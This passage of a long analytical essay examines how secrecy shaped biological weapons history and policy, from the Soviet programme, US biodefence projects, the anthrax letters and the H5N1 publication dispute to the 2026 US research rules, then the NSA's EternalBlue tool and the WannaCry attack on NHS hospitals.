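All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings about the United States. The KGB told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude, but Zilinskas thinks that military scientists and planners may have believed them.

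The United States had tried to show that it had ended its biological weapons programme, and let reporters watch it destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four around former weapons laboratories that the US government was turning over to cancer research. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was fair, because a tour of one closed site cannot rule out that the work has moved to another. Soviet officials later argued that it had moved to universities and private companies. They may have found this easy to believe because their own government was hiding weapons research in civilian institutes.

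American publications could also feed the suspicion. In 1970 an American army journal published an article speculating about weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would nearly always have meant that the government approved of the idea. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov would have seen the American article.

From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet spies false information about chemical and biological weapons, hoping to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Other American agencies did not know about these messages. The CIA and the National Security Council found out early in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) linked the operation to Dmitri Polyakov,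 a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans.

The operation was foolish, and secrecy inside the American government let it continue. Its effect on Soviet policy is harder to judge, and the leading historians have not always described it the same way. In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger passage, suggesting that the operation might have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that, in his view, the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

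Leitenberg based this view on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists. He also had Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, which never mention the American messages, but these date from at least 15 years after the decision. The papers that would settle the matter are still secret in Russia, and none of the officers who ran the programme has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was meant for attack. Most of what historians know comes from Biopreparat's scientists, including Alibek in his memoir, who did not have the clearance to learn why their leaders had decided on the expansion. Some of the more alarming reports about the programme have also proved unsupported. Leitenberg found no evidence, for instance, that the Soviet Union had biological warheads for missiles that could reach the United States.

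The Soviet Union started its programme in 1928, when no other country had one, so fear of America cannot explain how it began. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably also knew that the Americans had ended their own programme, since they saw the raw reports. It seems more likely that the supposed American programme helped Smirnov win over doubters and reassured scientists that their work was justified. Secrecy was essential to this, because a general told about a hidden American laboratory had no way to check whether it existed.

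The same history also contains good evidence for withholding some kinds of information. Shortly after the Second World War, Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on American biological weapons, published an article and a book about them. Some Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that these publications were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. In 1962 and 1972 the Pentagon carelessly released technical details of its weapons, which Soviet designers apparently copied. Publishing how the weapons worked helped Smirnov build his own, though better proof that the Americans had stopped might have weakened his case for doing so.

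### Secrecy and bad weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that secrecy also made such programmes less effective. Much of the skill of working with living organisms is hard to write down, so scientists learn it by working beside people who have it. Compartmentation stops them from sharing what they learn, and hiding a programme in civilian institutes can scatter the people who most need to talk to each other. She argues that money and equipment are therefore poor guides to what a secret programme can achieve.

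The Soviet record partly supports her view. The expansion of the early 1970s was supposed to produce new weapons through genetic engineering, yet the stockpiles of 1990 contained none. Secrecy was probably only one of the causes. Lysenko had left the country with few trained geneticists, and the research was difficult in any country. Soviet scientists had some successes in the laboratory, and by 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

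This is close to what Kantrowitz predicted, though he was worried that secrecy would weaken his own country's defences. When the secret work is on an illegal weapon, the rest of the world benefits if it goes badly, but people living near the plant may not. The anthrax that killed people in Sverdlovsk was an old-fashioned germ, so the weakness of the more ambitious research did not protect them.

### Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

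In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a large Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British leaders, ministers and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, repeatedly denied that it existed, although he knew it did. The Politburo member Lev Zaikov sent him a memo about biological weapons on 15 May 1990, which the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published.

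In the late 1980s, Gorbachev was opening nuclear sites to foreign scientists while his ministers discussed how to keep the biological weapons sites hidden. He could open the nuclear sites because everyone knew about the nuclear programme and no treaty banned it. Opening the biological sites would have meant admitting to years of lies when he was losing control of the country and needed the support of hardliners. Military officials also habitually lied to him and the Politburo, so he may not have known everything.

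Boris Yeltsin, who became leader of independent Russia at the end of 1991, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. Under American pressure, he admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and that it had continued until March of that year. In May, a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the Sverdlovsk epidemic. He promised to end the programme and dismiss the officers who ran it, but they kept their jobs.

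After more scientists defected, the United States and Britain said the work was still going on. In September 1992 they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to let them visit its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then obstructed the talks on how to arrange these visits, from 1993 until the talks ended in 1996. Yeltsin took little interest, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton.

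Western governments had more success at the civilian sites. They offered money to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry laboratories to peaceful work, and the accompanying visits assured them that the research there was legitimate. The defence ministry kept its three main biological institutes closed. Russia soon withdrew its earlier admission. By 1995 its diplomats were insisting that neither Russia nor the Soviet Union had ever had biological weapons, and in 1999 Vladimir Putin also denied that the old programmes had existed, according to NDU Press (2023).

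### The closed sites in 2025 and 2026

The Yekaterinburg compound is now a branch of the defence ministry's 48th Central Research Institute. Armed soldiers guard its entrance, and new blocks of flats stand beside its fence. Dossier Center counted at least 102 researchers there and obtained documents about a new laboratory, which opened in the late 2010s and cost more than 214 million roubles (about $2.9 million). It argues that some of the experiments make little sense as civilian medicine. That is a good reason for suspicion, but the institute's official task is defence against biological attack, and a scientist familiar with the Russian programme told Dossier Center that weapons research is often extremely difficult to distinguish from ordinary science.

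A second investigation, RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* (September 2026), describes a closed laboratory on an island in a reservoir north-west of Moscow. Builders finished it in the autumn of 2025, according to Libertatea's *Insula secretă din Rusia unde ar putea fi ascunse secrete despre arme*, a Romanian summary of the findings. The laboratory belongs to a civilian medical agency, but its director spent years at the 48th Institute and the institute's predecessor. The institute's site near Moscow has also been expanding since late 2021. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence alleged that the island laboratory was experimenting with dangerous viruses for the Russian armed forces.

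Leitenberg thinks the timing and the choice of staff suggest that military work may be expanding under civilian cover, which is how Biopreparat operated. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious reason to make the accusation. Both laboratories officially helped develop Russian COVID-19 vaccines, and Russia says it works only on protection. None of the published evidence shows that Russia is making biological weapons today, and outsiders cannot inspect the sites to check.

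Russia makes similar accusations against the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing American director of national intelligence, published material about some 40 laboratories there that had studied pathogens, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. Studying pathogens does not in itself break the convention. The United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about a violation. Russia asked the Security Council that November to set up an investigation, but the council refused. An accusation under the convention still does not automatically lead to an inspection.

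## American biodefence and the dispute over publishing dangerous flu research

In September 2001 the United States had to explain three secret biological research projects that reporters had uncovered. The projects imitated parts of a hostile weapons programme, and critics thought at least one of them broke the Biological Weapons Convention. Ten years later, American officials had to decide whether scientists working openly should publish experiments that had made a deadly flu virus spread between mammals.

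### Three secret projects

The United States began making biological weapons in secret during the Second World War. By 1969 the programme had produced a stockpile but few medical defences. On 25 November of that year President Nixon renounced the weapons and limited American research to defence. A government review had found that biological weapons had no useful military purpose and added nothing to deterrence, and that the country would be in more danger if others acquired them. The army destroyed its stocks, and biodefence became mainly an unclassified programme of medical research, centred on an army institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

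By the late 1990s American officials knew much more about the Soviet programme and feared that terrorists or smaller states would copy it. Some decided they had to reproduce parts of the threat to judge the country's defences. The first of three such projects began in 1997, according to The Times of London, and the New York Times revealed all three on 4 September 2001. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, identified the agency behind each.

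In Project Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb designed to scatter germs. The agency had feared that someone was selling these bomblets abroad, and made its own after failing to buy one. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory from equipment that anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The factory made only harmless microbes that resemble anthrax. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered to resist vaccines, to find out whether the American vaccine would still work.

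In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke told reporters that the work was consistent with American treaty obligations. Pentagon lawyers had reviewed and approved Jefferson, according to MDWiki's *Project Jefferson*. They had a good argument, because the convention bans germs in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and a small amount of a new strain made to test a vaccine has such a justification.

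Clear Vision was harder to defend. The exception for protective work is in the clause on germs, while a separate clause bans equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict" and has no exception for defence. Critics thought a bomblet was plainly such equipment, whatever its builders intended. Intelligence officials pointed out that the copy had no fuse and could not have worked as a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. That makes the official reading defensible, though the United States would probably not have accepted the same argument from Russia. Even some American officials thought the research tested the limits of the treaty, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001).

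The international lawyer Richard Falk argued in 1984 that only intent separates offensive from defensive biological research, which invites abuse and conceals it. Foreign governments have to infer intent from behaviour, and hiding a project makes them more likely to assume the worst. Members of the convention exchange annual declarations to reassure each other, but the United States had left these projects out of its own, according to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*.

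In July 2001 the Bush administration had also rejected a draft protocol that would have strengthened the convention. The protocol would have required the United States to reveal whether and where it was doing defensive research. When asked whether the secret projects had influenced the decision, Clarke replied "Absolutely not", but added that the protocol would have made biodefence very hard. If that was partly because foreigners would learn about biodefence projects, her explanation is close to the one she denied.

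The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), a journal on chemical and biological weapons, argued that other countries are usually reassured when a government routinely declares the location and general nature of its biodefence research. It said that if they learn the same facts from a leak, their officials can use them to argue for forbidden work of their own.

This seems right, and it would have allowed some secrecy. The United States could have declared that it was testing its vaccine against a new strain but classified the result. A failed vaccine would have been the kind of serious, unrepaired weakness the Defense Science Board thought essential to hide.

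The three projects damaged trust, though they are not known to have hurt anyone. The damage is hard to measure because the attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosure. Allied officials privately told the Acronym Institute that sympathy for the United States had kept them from showing their anger. Soviet weapons scientists had once believed KGB stories about hidden American laboratories, and after 2001 anyone inclined to believe such stories could cite the three projects as a real example.

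### The anthrax letters and the risk from insiders

Later that September and in October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two American senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The sender was still unknown in January 2002, when SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, was preparing its review of the year. The spores belonged to a strain that American laboratories used in research.

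The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) spent years pursuing the wrong man, former Fort Detrick scientist Steven Hatfill, who later received a settlement worth about $5.8 million. It then turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the army institute. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. In 2010 the FBI closed the case and concluded that he had acted alone.

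Part of the FBI's evidence was genetic. The spores in the letters included a few with unusual mutations, and investigators looked for the same mutations in about a thousand laboratory samples. The closest matches appeared to descend from a flask in Ivins's care. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed this work in 2011. It agreed that the results were consistent with an origin in the flask but thought the FBI had overstated the link, partly because the same mutations could have arisen independently in another batch. The committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

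The committee did not assess the other evidence, such as the late nights Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory, and no jury ever heard it. He remains the most likely suspect, but the case is unproven. Investigators might do better today, although a biodefence commission says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* from November 2026 that the country is still not fully ready to trace the next attack.

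If the FBI was right, someone inside the American biodefence programme carried out the worst biological attack in modern American history. The government responded to the attack by expanding the programme. Annual spending on civilian biodefence rose from several hundred million dollars to several billion, and universities and agencies built many more high-security laboratories. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that no agency was responsible for knowing how many of these laboratories there were.

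More laboratories mean more people with access to dangerous germs. If each of them had a one in 100,000 chance of misusing the germs in any year, the chance that somebody would do so would be about 1 per cent a year with 1,000 people and almost 10 per cent with 10,000. Nobody knows the real rate, and better screening could lower it enough to offset the larger numbers. But the expansion began in an emergency, years before the army and other agencies tightened their checks on staff.

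Secrecy explains much less of the case. The institute restricted entry to its laboratories, but most of its research was unclassified, and Ivins published his. His colleagues knew that he worked with anthrax. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his medical records contained ample reason to deny him access, and that the army could have consulted them. Publishing more about his research would not have revealed those reasons. The case is therefore evidence about haste and poor screening, and only weak evidence against classification. A classified laboratory might have screened him more thoroughly, but it would also have had fewer outsiders to notice something wrong.

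### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and spreads poorly between them, but it often kills those it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003, or about 53 per cent. The true rate is probably lower because mild cases are easy to miss. Even a small fraction of that rate would be alarming in a virus that spread easily, since the 1918 flu killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of about 2.5 per cent.

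In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 contagious between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result with a different experiment. The American government had funded the work. Fouchier sent his paper to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

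In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Flu researchers began a voluntary pause in January 2012. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the board looked at revised versions and changed its advice. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared by the end of June.

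The board had several reasons to change its mind. The revised papers made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, so the virus was less deadly than some members had understood. Members also heard more about how the results could help scientists watch for dangerous strains in nature. And nobody had found a practical, legal way to give the missing details only to the people who needed them. Under a 1985 directive from President Reagan, basic research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification when it needs control. That left little room for sharing a paper with some scientists and not others. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper abroad.

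The board heard some secret information, including a classified intelligence briefing. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to get the result they wanted. The public could read both papers but not all the advice behind the decision to release them.

Opponents thought the scientists should never have made the viruses. An accident could start a pandemic, and publishing the sequences would make it much easier for someone to build a dangerous strain on purpose. Supporters replied that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though not together, so the combination might arise naturally. Health officials who knew which mutations to look for could spot the danger sooner. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had helped fund the research, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in such an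 experiment.

In *The Fauci factor*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this research, replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments began. He adds that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that the next serious one came from a coronavirus. The point about the coronavirus proves little, because it can be worth watching flu even if another virus strikes first. His complaint about timing is much stronger. By the time the advisory board saw the papers, the viruses existed and the main result was public, so the board could decide only how much detail to release.

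Nobody is known to have misused either paper. Laboratories check new H5N1 samples for mutations of this kind, but it is unclear whether these checks have ever let a government act much earlier.

### Who should judge a dangerous finding?

Lewis and colleagues use the flu papers to show why a choice between openness and secrecy can be too simple. They suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors". Publishing the mutations helps anyone who wants to make a dangerous virus, but it also makes one that arises naturally easier to detect. An adviser therefore has to compare two threats that call for opposite policies.

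They offer several ways to estimate how hazardous a finding is. A finding should matter only if it adds much to what is already easy to learn. A weapon usually depends on many pieces of knowledge, and the most dangerous to reveal is the one an attacker would find hardest to discover, which may be a practical technique rather than a striking result. A finding is also more dangerous if it can replace something an attacker lacks, such as money or skill, and the danger can grow as equipment gets cheaper. When the size of a hazard is uncertain, they favour caution, because underestimating it could do far more harm than overestimating it.

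By these standards, publishing the mousepox paper required a stronger justification than publishing the botulinum sequence, because the paper could at worst lead to a catastrophe and the sequence to a new means of terror.

Lewis and colleagues also warn against trying to make research secret at a late stage, since a public row over a paper draws attackers' attention to it. Even a ban can draw attention to a weapon. Japan began its biological weapons programme partly because Western governments had agreed in the 1920s to prohibit such weapons, which suggested that they were useful. Lewis and colleagues would rather scientists and funders consider the danger before the work starts.

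In a 2006 report on biotechnology and security, the National Research Council recommended the freest possible exchange of information in the life sciences. It concluded that restricting the flow of information was unlikely to reduce the risk of misuse and would probably "weaken national and human security" by making it harder for society to protect itself, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Academy Views Biosecurity, Access to Information*.

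The botulinum false alarm, which secrecy made harder to check, supports the council's argument. That argument is weaker when a defence takes years to build. The United States approved its first smallpox drug in 2018, 17 years after the mousepox paper appeared. An attacker may also need years, but a government cannot count on that.

Lewis and colleagues accept that secrecy can hinder defence. They differ from the council mainly in wanting someone to judge hazardous findings case by case, which requires people who can do it well. The flu board had expert members and access to intelligence, yet it reversed itself in little more than three months. The reversal may show a willingness to learn, but it also gives reason to doubt that a board could reliably sort safe papers from dangerous ones. Judging experiments in advance would avoid the public dispute, but reviewers would know even less about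 what the research would find.

### The rules from 2012 to 2026

The government moved towards earlier review. Just before the board's reversal, the government issued a policy for research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) noted that officials could classify the research or stop funding it if milder precautions were not enough. Flu researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013, and the government published further rules the next month, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a health department panel to review proposals for research that could create a potential pandemic germ.

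The research was unclassified, but the reviews took place largely in secret, a complaint Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times. According to Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It never saw American-funded work on coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Health officials have said that work did not meet the definition for review. Outsiders could often read the results of risky experiments, but not officials' reasons for judging them safe enough to fund or deciding they needed no special review. A new policy in 2024 promised a yearly public summary, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quote a critic who thought the policy still disclosed far too little.

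On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump issued an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" work, meaning experiments that give a germ new and more harmful properties. He also directed officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave the order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other scientists called it vague.

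The replacement policy, United States Government (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and supersedes the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It applies to any germ or toxin if an experiment could do serious harm to society, whereas the United States Government (2024) policy relied partly on lists of particular germs. The new policy bars federal money for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily or defeats a vaccine. If such an outcome is merely possible, a new independent body must review the project first. Scientists have to flag their own work, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the proposals for which scientists report no such risk. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

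The rules mostly exempt purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new germs, but they apply once someone proposes to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to watch developments in AI and biology.

Lipsitch thought officials could interpret the policy too permissively or too restrictively, according to Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology argued that it would weaken the response to future outbreaks, and the society's chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*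 that the government should invest in safer laboratories instead.

These worries have some basis. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd priority for a policy about catastrophic outbreaks. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, the projects were still on hold in mid-November 2026 while scientists waited for detailed NIH guidance.

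Much private research also falls outside the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that in May 2025 no overarching federal law governed laboratory safety, and most federal rules did not apply to privately funded work. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. The administration says it needs a new law to go further.

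### Would the 2026 policy have caught the secret projects?

The policy covers government laboratories, including those that contractors run. It does not mention classified research or exempt it, so on a literal reading the Pentagon and the CIA must follow the same rules as a university.

Project Jefferson would probably have needed at least a review, because its purpose was to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat a vaccine. Its managers could have argued that the work would help protect soldiers, a benefit the policy allows reviewers to weigh. Clear Vision and Bacchus would probably have escaped review, since neither involved making a germ more dangerous. The policy would therefore not have covered the bomblet, which raised the most serious doubts about compliance with the treaty.

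Agencies can request a review within 30 days for research that is "critical to national security", but the most dangerous experiments remain banned. In that respect the policy is stricter than its predecessor, which let a department head exempt all research on a particular germ from review for 180 days in an emergency.

The new review body must publish the names of its members and an annual report on its recommendations. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), presents this as a way to restore public trust. But the report must leave out anything that might compromise national security, and the policy does not require reviewers to hold security clearances. The Pentagon or the CIA could decide that no reviewer was cleared to see a secret project, and the public would have no obvious way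 of finding out.

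## EternalBlue: a secret software flaw that leaked

Secret research on germs may get no outside review if no reviewer has the right clearance. The American government does have a board with security clearance to review the secret flaws its spies find in ordinary software. The National Security Agency (NSA) used one such flaw for years through a tool called EternalBlue. The tool leaked in 2017, and attackers used it to lock British hospitals out of their computers.

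### What a spy agency gains from a flaw

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an intruder read files or run commands on someone else's computer. When the software's maker learns of such a flaw, it writes a correction, called a patch, which protects users once they install it. A flaw the maker doesn't know about has no patch. Security experts call it a "zero-day" because defenders have had zero days to prepare.

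An agency with a zero-day may be able to spy on anyone who runs the software, sometimes for years. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes these flaws as a strategic resource in the rivalry between the United States and China. But ministries, banks and hospitals worldwide run the same few products. If the agency reports the flaw, it protects its targets along with everyone else. If it keeps the flaw secret, its own citizens stay exposed to any criminal or foreign spy who finds the same flaw or steals the agency's tool.

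The agency cannot easily arrange a secret repair for its friends, because a company has to tell thousands or even millions of people how to apply a patch, and attackers will soon hear about it too. The law professor Peter Swire, who had advised President Clinton on privacy, made this point in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001).

### From spying tool to WannaCry

EternalBlue was a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former NSA employees told the Washington Post, in a story the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. One called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another said using it was "like fishing with dynamite". Early versions often crashed the computers they entered, so NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target.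 Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One former employee said that if a target had discovered the tool and turned it on the United States, the whole Department of Defense would have been vulnerable.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a first batch of NSA tools, which worked against equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet, according to Fortune (2016). Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. An NSA contractor, Harold Martin, had allegedly taken almost all of the agency's hacking tools, but that does not show that he passed them on.

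The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue. The date of the warning is not public. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. The NSA officials who had warned Microsoft did not tell the public how serious the flaw was, as Goodin notes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that combined EternalBlue with code that spread it from one computer to the next. It scrambled files and demanded a ransom to restore them. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, says in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* puts the number of computers at more than 300,000.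 The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Staff at 34 trusts were locked out of infected devices. The other 46 reported disruption without being locked out. Some of these had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution and gone back to pen and paper. The program also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, including operations, and hospitals in five areas had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. On the first evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking more devices. No NHS organisation paid the ransom. The auditors could not find out how much the attack cost, but in 2018 the health department estimated the cost at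 £92 million.

A second program, NotPetya, followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. A White House assessment put NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion, and Western governments blamed the Russian military. Flashpoint (2017), a security company, links the spread of both programs to a Windows flaw, but EternalBlue was only part of the cause. The attackers first got into many companies through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, and NotPetya also used stolen passwords to spread to computers that had Microsoft's patch.

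### Who decides whether to tell the maker

For years the NSA alone decided which flaws to report. In spring 2014 the Obama administration started a process in which several agencies reviewed the flaws together. The Trump administration published the rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry, as the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the decision.

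An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. A review board then tries to agree on whether to disclose it, and votes if it can't. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review that flaw again every year.

Ten departments and offices sit on the board. The Defense Department (which includes the NSA), the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have obvious reasons to keep flaws secret. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, uses flaws in investigations but also prosecutes hackers. The other members are the departments of Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, and the White House budget office. The health department has no seat, and the State Department is the only member that might consider the interests of a British hospital.

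Under the published criteria, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users will install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations. It also considers the damage to American companies and foreign relations if people learn that the government knew about the flaw. The policy favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

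EternalBlue shows how hard these criteria are to apply, because the wide use of Windows was a reason both to keep the flaw secret and to disclose it. Samir Jain, a former White House official, told the Post that flaws in widely used software can give access to more targets, which makes them valuable, but can also do more harm.

The rules require an annual report, but only its summary has to be unclassified. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, said that the agency reported about 90 per cent of the flaws it discovered to the software's makers. That percentage doesn't show how dangerous the unreported flaws were, or how long the agency had used the ones it reported. The intelligence director's office has said that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

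The rules also have exceptions. A contract with a company or an agreement with a foreign government can prevent disclosure, so a firm that sells the government a hacking tool may be able to insist that nobody tells the software's maker about the flaw it exploits. The rules cover "newly discovered" flaws, and the NSA was using EternalBlue before the 2014 process began. There is no public evidence that anyone outside the agency reviewed it before the theft. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) concludes that the NSA turned to the process only when it could no longer keep the flaw secret.

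### Did the NSA wait too long?

The NSA's defenders say it cannot gather foreign intelligence without tools like this. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director, called disclosing every flaw "unilateral disarmament". Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 rules, argued that some flaws help the government pursue very capable adversaries it might otherwise miss (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Defenders also point out that Microsoft released its patch two months before WannaCry. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought that the disclosure process had worked but that a senior official should have told the world how urgent the patch was.

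The NHS had two months to install the patch and received at least two official alerts to do so. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had unpatched or outdated Windows systems. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so they could have been patched. Better firewall settings would also have protected them. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. None had passed, but the agency had no power to make them improve.

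These failures weaken the NSA's defence as well as the case against it. If large organisations take months to install a patch, a warning after the theft is too late for many of them. The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities?* argues that a warning five years earlier would have protected many more people. That seems right, because computers that hospitals bought or rebuilt in those years would probably have come with the fix. Some neglected machines would have stayed vulnerable, and criminals could have studied the patch to find the flaw, but they would have had to build their own tool instead of downloading one that the NSA had spent years improving.

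It is hard to say whether the NSA should have reported the flaw as soon as it found it, because the public can't see how valuable the intelligence gathered using it was. The NSA's case for waiting was much weaker after August 2016, when it knew that some of its tools had leaked. Microsoft released its patch seven months later.

### When disclosure helps security

Many computer scientists had long distrusted relying on secrecy as the NSA did. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should stay safe even if the enemy stole everything but the key. Security experts now use "security by obscurity" as an insult for protection that depends on nobody knowing how something works. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that obscurity can slow an attacker down, but they object to relying on it because the flaw remains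 and outsiders who could have reported it never get to look. Most experts favour reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker before telling the public, so that the maker has time to write a patch.

Openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will look, though. Anyone can read Linux's code, but a serious flaw introduced in 2017 wasn't found until an AI scan in 2026.

Swire argued that hiding a defence works best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and cannot tell each other what they learned. His example was a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but the next ones will see the hole and walk around it. Attacks on popular software meet none of the three conditions, because a hacker can easily try thousands of times, practise on a private copy and post the results for everyone. Openness also improves the software over time, because outsiders find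 flaws and the maker has to fix them to protect its reputation.

Surveillance is Swire's main exception. An intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. EternalBlue was like the camera while only the NSA had it, which explains how the secret lasted more than five years. Once the Shadow Brokers published it, anyone could use it against any unpatched Windows computer, as often as they liked. There were millions of possible victims, and the people at Microsoft, who were best able to protect them, had not known about the flaw.

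The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's comparisons with physical security. He wrote that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know when someone has hacked them. The NSA had the same problem, because a thief who copies a tool leaves the original behind. An agency that plans to warn the software's maker as soon as its secret gets out may find out too late.

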